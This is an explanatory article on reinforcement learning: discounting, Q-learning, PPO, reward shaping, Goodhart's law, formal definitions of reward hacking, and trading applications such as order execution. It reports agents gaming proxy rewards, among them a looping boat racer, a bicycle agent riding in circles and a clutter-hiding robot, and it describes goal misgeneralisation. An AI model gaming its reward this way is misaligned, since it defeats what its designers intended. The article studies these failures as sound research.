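# Reinforcement learning in trading, games, web browsing and recommendation, and how the choice of reward shapes behaviour

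## What reinforcement learning optimises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The system receives rewards for its actions rather than being shown the right answer, and a training algorithm makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely next time. People have used the method to break up large share orders, to play Go and the video game Dota 2 against professionals, to operate web browsers for users, and to choose which video or article a person sees next.

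The designers of a reinforcement learning system decide what earns the reward. Often they cannot write down exactly what they want, so they reward something close to it that they can measure.

### States, actions and rewards

The learning system is the *agent*, and whatever it interacts with is the *environment*. At each step the agent observes a *state*, such as the position on a board, or the number of shares it still has to sell and the prices on offer. It takes an *action*, and the environment returns a numerical *reward* and a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, usually a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a probability for every available action. The *reward function* is the formula or judge that determines the reward.

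In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) propose that any problem of learning to pursue a goal can be reduced to three signals, state, action and reward, though they say this scheme may not usefully represent every case. The reward is always a single number, even when states and actions are long lists of quantities. A bank that cares about both profit and risk therefore has to combine them into one number before training starts, which means deciding how much profit it would give up for a given reduction in risk.

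This set-up is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists queueing, inventory control and recommender systems among its applications. Real tasks fit the assumption loosely. A poker player cannot see the other hands, and a trading agent cannot see what other traders are about to do. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field's algorithms, describes two common workarounds, which are feeding the policy the last several observations and using a network with a memory.

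Many tasks are divided into *episodes*, such as a game, an order to complete by the close of trading, or an errand on a website. Each episode ends at a terminal state, and the next one starts afresh. Other tasks have no natural end. Recommending items to the same person for years is close to this kind of task.

### Return and discounting

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some step onward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

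$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Chance may enter through the environment and through the policy itself, so the objective is an average over what might happen:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

$J(\pi)$ is the discounted sum of rewards that the policy $\pi$ collects, on average, in an episode that ends at step $T$. Training is a search for a policy with a high $J$. The designers' goals affect that search only through the rewards, the discount factor and the training environment.

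The discount factor $\gamma$ can change what an agent does even when the reward function stays the same. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, which ends the episode, or wait for a reward of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that is 20 steps away is worth $10 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 1.22$ now, so the better policy is to wait. If it is 22 steps away, it is worth $10 \times 0.9^{22} \approx 0.98$, so the better policy is to take the 1. (Sutton and Barto start the count one step later, so in their notation the switch also comes one step later.) Raising $\gamma$ to 0.99 makes the reward 22 steps away worth about 8.0, so the better policy is again to wait.

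Murphy notes that $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, can be treated as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. A discount factor of 0.9 then suits an interaction of about ten steps, and 0.99 suits one of about a hundred. If each step of a recommender is one item shown, a discount factor of 0.9 gives an event a hundred items later a weight of roughly 0.00003, so whether the user still subscribes next month hardly affects the objective.

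Too little discounting also causes problems. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot in a maze receives a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. After some training, the robot shows no improvement. Its return is 1 whether it escapes in ten steps or ten thousand, so the objective doesn't reward speed. A discount factor below 1 would give faster escapes a higher return, as would a reward of −1 for every step spent inside.

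### How training improves a policy

An algorithm with a complete description of how the environment responds to every action could in principle compute the best policy directly, at least for a small problem. Reinforcement learning is for cases where no such description is available, and it instead finds an approximately optimal policy by interacting with the environment (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

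One family of methods learns what actions are worth. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well from then on. Q-learning starts with arbitrary guesses and corrects them after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The agent moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives $r$. Adding $r$ to the discounted value of the best action available in $s'$ gives a slightly better-informed estimate of the value of the action it took. The algorithm moves the old estimate a fraction $\eta$ (the learning rate) of the way towards this target. If the old estimate is 5, the reward 1, the best next value 10, the discount factor $\gamma$ 0.9 and $\eta$ 0.1, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ and the estimate rises from 5 to 5.5. Over many repetitions, the value of a distant reward spreads backwards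 to the actions that lead to it.

The policy is then to take the action with the highest $Q$. An agent that always did so would never correct its estimate of an action it had underrated, so designers usually make it explore, for instance by having it act at random one time in ten. These random actions cost money in a market but not in a game.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. If $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the training algorithm moves them in the direction

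$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This is an average over the $N$ steps the agent has just taken. $\hat{A}_t$ estimates the *advantage* of the action taken at step $t$, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's usual result from that state. The gradient term is the change in parameters that would make the action more probable. Their product raises the probability of actions that did better than usual and lowers that of actions that did worse. Murphy notes that these methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, whereas Q-learning can diverge once a neural network approximates the values. Policy gradients also work easily with continuous actions, such as the size of an order. However, the gradient estimates vary a great deal from batch to batch, and learning can be slow.

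A single large update on a noisy estimate can wreck a policy that was working. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a policy-gradient method with a brake for this. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compute the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new policy's probability of an action and the old policy's, and maximise the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

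With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if the old policy chose an action 10% of the time, raising its probability above 12% earns no further credit, however good the action looked. Clipping limits only the credit for improvements, because the minimum keeps the full penalty when an update has made matters worse. It removes the incentive to move the policy further but does not prevent the move, which is why *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an approximation to a true limit on the size of an update.

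Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any other limit on the policy update, though the second average is negative only because of one task, a running "half cheetah". On 49 Atari games, PPO learned faster than a rival algorithm called ACER but did not generally reach higher final scores. PPO had the best average score over the whole of training in 30 games, against 18 for ACER, but ACER led by 28 games to 19 over the last hundred episodes.

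### Where the experience comes from

PPO is an *on-policy* method, which means it learns from actions that the current policy chose and has to collect fresh data after updating that policy. Q-learning is *off-policy*, so it can learn from an older policy's records or from human demonstrations, because its formula uses the best next action regardless of what the agent did next.

That is attractive to a company with years of user logs. But a log holds outcomes only for actions the old recommender took. If it never showed documentaries to teenagers, the log contains no evidence of how they would have responded, and the estimated values for that choice are guesses. Since Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimated value, it will tend to favour guesses that are too high.

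A *simulator* is a software model of the market, game, website or user population, and designers can combine one with either kind of method. They build simulators because training requires so much experience. The robot tests of PPO took a million steps per task, and a million experimental trades would ruin most firms. In a simulator, those steps cost little and mistakes do no harm. However, the resulting policy is fitted to the simulator and may perform worse where the real environment differs.

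### Three ways to get the wrong behaviour

The *intended objective* is what the designers want done, the *reward function* is what they wrote down, and the *learned behaviour* is what the trained policy does. A mismatch can arise between the objective and the reward function, or between the reward function and the behaviour, and the fix depends on which it is.

Sometimes the reward does not match what the designers want. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, imagine a household robot whose designers want a tidy house but reward it for minimising visible clutter. The robot could earn that reward by hiding things in the wrong cabinets. More training would not fix this, because the robot would only learn to hide things sooner.

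In other cases the simulator is wrong. Suppose the designers of a trading agent want profit and reward it, but their simulator fills orders of any size at the quoted price. In a real market, a large purchase pushes the price up. The agent will learn to place enormous orders that are profitable only in the simulator. Dharna and colleagues likewise distinguish gaming a training signal from a model breaking the intended constraints of its training environment and doing things its developers had thought impossible.

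Learning can also fail when the reward and the simulator are both sound. For example, a browsing agent that is rewarded only for completing a flight booking, and that starts by clicking at random, may never complete one and so have nothing to learn from. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is known as reward shaping, but these rewards may themselves be wrong.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct, a failure called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Reaching the end and collecting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and the agent had learned to reach the end. *Goal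 Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts this with an agent that fails to act usefully in new conditions. An agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal might be more dangerous, because it can use those skills to reach very bad states. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give examples from several kinds of deep-learning system, so the effect is not limited to one video game.

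A designer can often tell these failures apart by comparing the reward in training with the reward in real use. If the policy earns high reward in real use but its designers are unhappy with what it does, the reward function is probably at fault. If reward is low even in training, the problem is probably in learning. If reward is high in training but collapses in real use, the cause is harder to identify, because it could be a faulty simulator or a misgeneralised goal. These faults can also occur together, in which case a single reward figure cannot separate them.

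### Four fields, one framework

Trading, games, web browsing and recommendation all involve sequences of decisions in which each action changes the situation for the next. Selling shares now moves the price of the remaining shares, and a wrong click leads to a different page. Designers most readily ignore this effect in recommendation. Murphy presents online advertising as a *contextual bandit*, a simplified problem in which the system sees a page, picks an advertisement and earns a reward for a click, and its choice does not affect what it sees next. This simplification makes learning much easier, but it assumes that nothing the system shows a person affects what that person will want later.

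Mistakes matter much more in some of these fields than in others. The comparison below is a judgement based on the nature of the tasks, and individual systems will not all fit it.

| Field | Cost of an error in live use | Quality of simulators | Delay before the outcome that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Immediate loss of money | Plenty of past data, but it records a market without the agent's own orders | Seconds for one trade, months to tell skill from luck |
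| Games | Close to nothing | Exact, since the game is its own simulator | Until the end of the game |
| Web browsing | From a wasted minute to an unwanted purchase | Fair for copies of sites, but live sites change | Until the end of the task, if anyone can verify it |
| Recommendation | Small per item, possibly large across millions of users | Weak, since it has to model how people respond | Clicks at once, satisfaction after weeks or months |

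Mistakes in the reward are easiest to discover in games, because designers can watch the agent play, change the reward and train again. Recommendation perhaps has the worst combination of problems, with weak simulators and outcomes that arrive long after the action. Designers are therefore strongly tempted to reward clicks, which are immediate and plentiful.

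## Writing a reward: outcomes, proxies and shaping

The designer of a reward must decide which events add or subtract points and how many, when an episode ends, and how much later rewards count. Changing any of these can change the best policy. In a small invented example, an agent that heads straight from the start of a course to the finish arrives at step 20 and receives 10 points, and the episode ends. An item beside the start gives 1 point and keeps reappearing, so an agent that circles there can collect it every 5 steps. The designers want the agent to finish, and they added the item so that it would receive some reward early in training.

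### Outcomes or progress

A *sparse* reward arrives only at rare events, such as winning a game or completing a purchase, while a *dense* reward arrives at most steps. Rewarding only the outcome keeps the reward close to the intended objective and leaves the agent free to find methods its designers had not thought of. Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a documentation page for a driving simulator, also argues for simple rewards. The simulator's designers do not reward a safe distance to the car in front, because they expect an agent to keep its distance anyway in case that car brakes. By contrast, Brodeur recalls a reward function of almost 400 lines of code in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, an account of an internship at the game company Ubisoft.

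A sparse reward is hard to learn from because the agent may rarely earn it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained a PPO agent to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. The agent saw only the squares near it and earned a reward only at the goal. In the first 50,000 steps, 61% of episodes ended in the lava. Later the agent learned to avoid the lava and rarely died, but it did not always find the gap. It still ran out of time in about 22% of episodes, and in 88% of those it had never crossed the line.

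Rewards for progress are meant to help with this, and much depends on whether the agent can collect them more than once. In the invented task, with a discount factor of 0.99, finishing is worth $10 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 8.2$. Circling forever is worth

$$0.99^{5} + 0.99^{10} + 0.99^{15} + \cdots = \frac{0.99^{5}}{1-0.99^{5}} \approx 19.4$$

The best policy is therefore to circle and never finish, and a better training algorithm will only find that policy sooner. A boat-racing agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) behaved similarly in a real game.

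If the item appeared only once, the best policy would be to fetch it and then finish at step 25, for a return of about 8.7. Most designers could accept that five-step detour. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly says that a one-time milestone bonus can still change which course of action scores best, but that repeated bonuses are the more direct problem because they can favour longer episodes or delayed endings.

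The best-known case of a progress reward gone wrong comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, who wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

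### Penalties and their weights

An obvious fix is to penalise the agent for behaviour the designers don't want. Since the reward is a single number, the size of each penalty determines how much reward the agent must gain elsewhere to make up for that behaviour.

Suppose the designers of the invented task subtract a small penalty for every step. Circling goes on forever and finishing takes only 20 steps, so a penalty above about 0.14 per step makes finishing the better choice. Now suppose the agent can also drive off the course at step 2, which ends the episode with no reward. Once the penalty exceeds about 0.51, driving off is the best policy, because the reward of 10 at the finish no longer outweighs the penalties for the remaining steps. Any penalty between those two figures gives the intended behaviour. A few lines of algebra give the range here, but nobody can do that calculation for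 a game or a market, so designers have to search for it by training repeatedly.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarises Pan and colleagues' classification of faulty proxies into three kinds. *Misweighting* means the reward contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions, and it is the only kind that tuning the weights can fix. An *ontological* error means the reward measures a different quantity from the one the designers care about, such as clicks instead of satisfaction. A *scope* error means it measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time.

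Constrained reinforcement learning, the subject of Brodeur's project, is an alternative to adding up many weighted terms. The designers set a limit on some quantity, such as time spent off the road, and the agent maximises its reward within that limit. A limit is often easier to state than a weight, because people can understand "off the road for at most 1% of the time" without reference to the other terms. The designers still have to choose the right quantity to limit.

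### The end of the episode and the discount factor

In the invented task, circling earns more reward than finishing, partly because finishing ends the episode, which stops further reward. Designers can change that rule or the discount factor without changing the rewards.

| Version of the task | Return from finishing without delay | Return from circling to the end | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
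| Discount factor 0.99, no time limit | 8.2 | 19.4 | Circle forever |
| Discount factor 0.95, no time limit | 3.6 | 3.4 | Finish |
| Discount factor 0.9, no time limit | 1.2 | 1.4 | Circle forever |
| Discount factor 0.99, episode stops after step 50 | 8.2 | 7.7 | Circle for 30 steps, then finish (11.1) |
| Discount factor 0.99, agent returns to the start after each finish | 44.9 | 19.4 | Finish again and again |

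With a time limit, the agent finishes at the last possible moment, after picking up six items. Designers who check only whether it finishes would think the limit had worked. Returning the agent to the start when it finishes works better, because it no longer gives anything up by finishing.

Changing the discount factor is a poor way to fix this problem. Finishing has the higher return only when the discount factor is between about 0.925 and 0.960. Above that range, the endless supply of items is worth more than finishing, and below it, the finish is too far away to count for much. A designer who tried 0.99 and then 0.9 would see the agent circle both times and might conclude that the discount factor made no difference. Designers also usually need to choose the discount factor according to how far ahead the agent should look, and they can't do that if they are using it to patch a bad reward.

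### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of progress reward that cannot create a profitable loop. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is a rough estimate of how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

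$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential-based shaping adds a reward equal to the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one. The agent generally gains reward by moving to a more promising state and loses roughly as much by moving back.

To see what this does to a whole episode, take one with three moves and add up the bonuses, discounting each as usual:

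$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\right] + \left[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\right] + \left[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\right]$$

The potentials of $s_1$ and $s_2$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. In an episode of $T$ moves, the discounted bonuses therefore add up to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

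Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends removes the first term and leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$. In a task that never ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks towards zero, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed bounds. Either way, the policy $\pi$ has a new expected return of

$$J'(\pi) = J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s_0)\right]$$

The agent does not choose where it starts, so the last term is the same for every policy. Subtracting it from every policy's return cannot change how the policies rank.

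In the invented task, the designers can remove the item and use a potential that rises evenly from −2 at the start to 0 at the finish. An agent that finishes then earns 10.2, made up of 8.2 for finishing and 2 in shaping, while an agent that circles forever earns 2. The gap is 8.2, the same as with neither item nor shaping. Each five-step lap still earns about 0.1. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. Individual steps round a loop may earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total return by looping.

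The same arithmetic explains why the agent rode the bicycle in circles. With a potential based on distance to the goal, it would have lost about as much reward on the half of the circle that leads away from the goal as it gained on the other half.

Designers can easily break the conditions by accident. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first yields $1000\gamma$ and the second $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent learns to prefer the worse ending for any discount factor above about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to zero removes the problem. Grześ applies the same rule to episodes that a time limit cuts off. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead kept the ordinary potential at their limit of 324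 steps, where discounting had reduced the leftover term to about 4% of the potential.

The shaping formula must also use the same $\gamma$ as the return. Without discounting, the proof needs a further assumption, which Klassen states as every policy eventually reaching a final state. The potential may change during training, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to keep improving its potential.

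Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from positive linear rescaling, any other change to the reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. A different bonus can be harmless in a particular task, but someone has to check that it is.

Adding a potential preserves the best policy under the designers' original reward, even if that reward is faulty. If they had kept the item and added a potential, circling would still have been the best policy.

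### Shaping and the speed of learning

The guarantee is about which policy is best, but training may still fail to find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by steering exploration away from useful states.

Q-learning begins with guesses about the value of each action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that a learner whose initial guesses come from the potential makes the same updates as one that starts without them and receives shaping rewards. A potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is. The perfect guess would be the value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who knew those values would have little need for training. The proof covers Q-learning with a table of values, and *A Unified Framework for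 Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* cautions against assuming that it holds for neural networks.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much the choice of potential affects PPO. For each of several rewards, they trained ten agents for three million steps. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the shortest path around the lava. As a control, they added a naive bonus that rewarded getting closer without penalising moving away, the same fault as in the bicycle reward. The results below are for the lava task with a seven-by-seven-square view.

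| Added reward | Success rate at the end of training | Share of early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 23% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 53% |
| Potential from shortest path | 93% | 29% |
| Naive bonus for getting closer | 0% | 8% |

None of the 20 agents with the naive bonus learned either this task or an easier one with a wall in place of the lava. They went in loops in nearly every episode. Agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than agents without shaping, though the difference was only just statistically significant with this view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with a narrower one. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit, presumably because a straight line to the goal often runs into the lava.

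The deaths in the straight-line runs come from a rule the guarantee depends on, that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. The potential was negative everywhere else, and falling into lava ends the episode. Halfway along the route, a step into the lava therefore earned about 0.5 in shaping, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Over a complete episode, dying earned no more shaping than reaching the goal, so it was never the best policy, but an agent that has hardly ever reached the goal has little evidence of that. Extra failures like these are only a nuisance in a simulator, but they would matter much more to a firm training an agent with real money.

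Shaping sometimes hurt learning even with the better potential. On the easier task with the narrower view, three of ten agents shaped with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all ten without shaping did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the potential was rewarding agents for standing still, but two of ten agents failed even after they shifted it to penalize standing still. They did not determine the cause. The experiments used two tiny grid tasks and one set of training parameters, so the percentages will not carry over to a market or a website. The shortest-path potential also required a complete map, which designers seldom have outside games and mazes.

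### Goodhart's law

Often the original reward is itself a proxy, and then shaping cannot help. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, quote the familiar short form of the law, which is named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In their example, exam marks normally reflect knowledge, but students under enough pressure to do well may raise their marks without learning more, for instance by cheating. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that training on a proxy will at first improve the true objective and later damage it.

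Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small artificial environments. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and mixed in varying amounts of the other to produce a series of proxies. As they optimised each proxy harder, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The drops were less severe for agents that discounted the future heavily. The percentage is weak evidence about how often real proxies fail, because it depends on how the researchers drew the rewards, and designers do not choose proxies by mixing in random rewards. The experiments do show that the pattern can occur without a clever agent or an unusual environment.

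Their explanation is geometric. A policy's discounted *visit counts* measure how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits given less weight. Its expected return is the sum of each count multiplied by the corresponding reward. The visit counts that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function determines the direction in which return increases fastest. If the true reward and the proxy have similar directions, changing the policy to increase the proxy return usually increases the true return too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can only move along it. The direction along the face that still increases the proxy return may reduce the true return. The proxy score can't reveal when this happens, because it keeps rising.

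### Unhackable proxies

Is there a proxy for which this can never happen? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question an exact form. A true reward and a proxy are *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

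If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, so improving a policy according to the proxy may leave its true reward unchanged but can never lower it.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because leaving out one room is never enough to reverse a ranking. Rewarding all three rooms equally when their values differ can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

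The example works because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can instead clean each room with some probability, the proxy that ignores the kitchen also fails. A robot that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, scores 0.6 under the proxy and has a true value of 0.6. A robot that cleans the attic 50% of the time and always cleans the kitchen scores only 0.5 under the proxy, but its true value is 1.5.

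Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Because return is a weighted sum of visit counts, if neither condition holds, some small change in those counts raises one return and lowers the other. Slightly adjusting a stochastic policy's action probabilities can produce that change. Rescaling the true reward or adding potential-based shaping keeps the proxy unhackable because neither alters the ranking. A proxy that omits something that affects the ranking is hackable.

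When the set of policies is finite, there are gaps between them, so arbitrarily small changes of policy are no longer possible. If we gradually change the direction of the true reward, any two policies must tie before they swap places. The reward at the first tie ranks those two policies equally but doesn't reverse the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues used this to prove that any finite set of policies has such a proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later showed that the proof omits a condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, and treats this as a minor oversight.

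This exception is of limited use. It covers the deterministic policies of a small environment, but PPO trains networks that give every action some probability. Considering only policies that score well, or nearly deterministic ones, does not help either, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction. The proof also constructs the proxy from the true reward, which the designers were unable to write down.

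Even so, the theorem is a weak reason to expect any particular agent to misbehave. A pair of rewards is hackable if they rank just two policies in opposite orders, and training may never come near either policy. The definition also counts harmless cases. Skalse and colleagues note that a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, though an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find such a policy. They call their definition "arguably too strict". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that knowing a pair is hackable does not show whether the trained policy is good or bad. Almost every proxy that designers use is hackable in this sense, so the label cannot help them choose between proxies.

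*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a usable definition of reward hacking has to separate reasonable proxies from unrelated rewards and set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which requires the proxy and the true reward to be correlated under a reference policy. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

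Suppose the reference in the invented task is a slow agent that reaches the finish at step 40, for a true return of 6.7. An agent that circles forever does worse, with a true return of 0. An agent that fetches a single item and finishes at step 25 has a true return of 7.8. That is below the 8.2 it could have had but better than the slow agent, so a designer would probably keep it. This comparison requires measuring the true return, which is easy on a race course and much harder for a recommender whose users decide months later whether to stay.

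## Executing large orders and making markets

The true return is far easier to measure in trading than in recommendation because it is an amount of money. Two trading tasks also have a narrow aim, since neither requires the agent to pick companies that will do well over the coming year. In *order execution*, a broker must buy or sell a fixed number of shares by a deadline without pushing the price the wrong way. In *market making*, a trader continually offers to buy and sell a share at slightly different prices and tries to earn the difference.

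### How an order moves the price

Both tasks take place in a *limit order book*, an exchange's list of unfilled offers. A *limit order* sets a price and stays in the book until somebody accepts it. A *market order* trades at once with the best offers already there. The highest price a buyer offers is the *bid*, and the lowest price a seller asks is the *ask*. The gap between them is the *spread*, and their midpoint is the *mid-price*.

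*Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner, Savani and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a small order book in which the lowest ask is 100.50 and buyers want 35 shares at 100.00, 3 at 99.75 and 11 at 99.50. A market order to sell 49 shares fills all three bids at an average of 99.87 a share, about 38 basis points (hundredths of a percent) below the mid-price of 100.25. A limit order to sell at 100.50 would get a better price, but perhaps nobody will take it, and the price may fall in the meantime.

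### Selling by a deadline

Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution*, trained agents to manage this trade-off. They had a year and a half of millisecond order data for Amazon, Qualcomm and NVIDIA shares, and used 12 months for training and 6 for testing. The agent had to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares within two or eight minutes. For a sale, the set-up was as follows:

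- The state was the time elapsed and the number of shares left, plus, in some versions, facts about the book such as the spread.
- The action was the price, relative to the ask, of a limit order for all the remaining shares. The agent could revise it at a few fixed moments, such as every 30 seconds.
- The reward was the money received for any shares sold. When time ran out, a market order sold the rest, however poor the price.

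To compare shares with different prices, the designers measured the proceeds against the mid-price at the start of the episode and called the shortfall the trading cost. The forced sale at the end is important because it includes the cost of unsold shares in the same reward, so the designers did not have to invent a penalty for missing the deadline and choose its size.

Their algorithm resembles Q-learning but works backwards from the deadline. When no time remains, there is only one possible action, so its cost is easy to estimate. The algorithm then finds the best price one step before the deadline, then two steps before, and so on. At each point in the data, it tries every action with every possible number of shares left. This shortcut assumes that the agent's orders do not change the later state of the book. In testing, the simulator kept the effects of the agent's orders, but the traders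 in the historical records could not react to them.

The main baseline was a "submit and leave" strategy, which places one limit order at a well-chosen price and sells whatever is left at the deadline. Agents that knew only how much time and how many shares were left cut trading costs by between 27% and 36% relative to that strategy. They learned to accept worse prices when time was short or many shares remained. For agents that also had information about the order book, the improvement reached 50% or more.

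The imbalance between the volumes on offer at the bid and the ask predicted costs well, but adding it to the state saved only 0.13%, because the best action was the same whatever the imbalance.

Nevmyvaka and colleagues ignored fees and delays. Such simplifications are common. *The Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Finance* (Pippas, Ludvig and Turkay, 2024), a review of 167 publications, notes that researchers often treat transaction costs as fixed and assume that orders will go through. Researchers also often assume that an investor cannot influence the market. This may be nearly true for an order of 5,000 shares in a heavily traded company, but for an order that is large relative to the market, it removes much of the problem that execution is meant to solve. The assumption also hides abuses such as spoofing (posting orders to mislead other traders), because the traders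 in recorded market data cannot react to false orders.

### What banks have said about live use

RBC Capital Markets launched Aiden, a trading platform based on deep reinforcement learning, in October 2020 (Markets Media, *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform*, 2020). Its first product was a VWAP algorithm for US and Canadian shares (RBC Capital Markets, *Award highlights innovative, collaborative approach to deliver a real-world AI solution*). VWAP, the volume-weighted average price, is the average price of all trades in a period, weighted by trade size. A second algorithm followed (RBC Borealis, *RBC Capital Markets announces the launch of Aiden Arrival*), and the bank also planned to extend the technology to currencies and interest-rate products (*RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*).

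RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* describes the task as trading a given quantity within a time window at prices that minimise the loss relative to a benchmark. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal if the reward is based on it. An arrival-price benchmark, like the one Nevmyvaka and colleagues used, compares the result with the price when the order came in, so the measured loss includes any price move the broker caused. VWAP includes the broker's own trades, so if one client's order made up all the trading in a period, the broker would match VWAP exactly, however far it had pushed the price.

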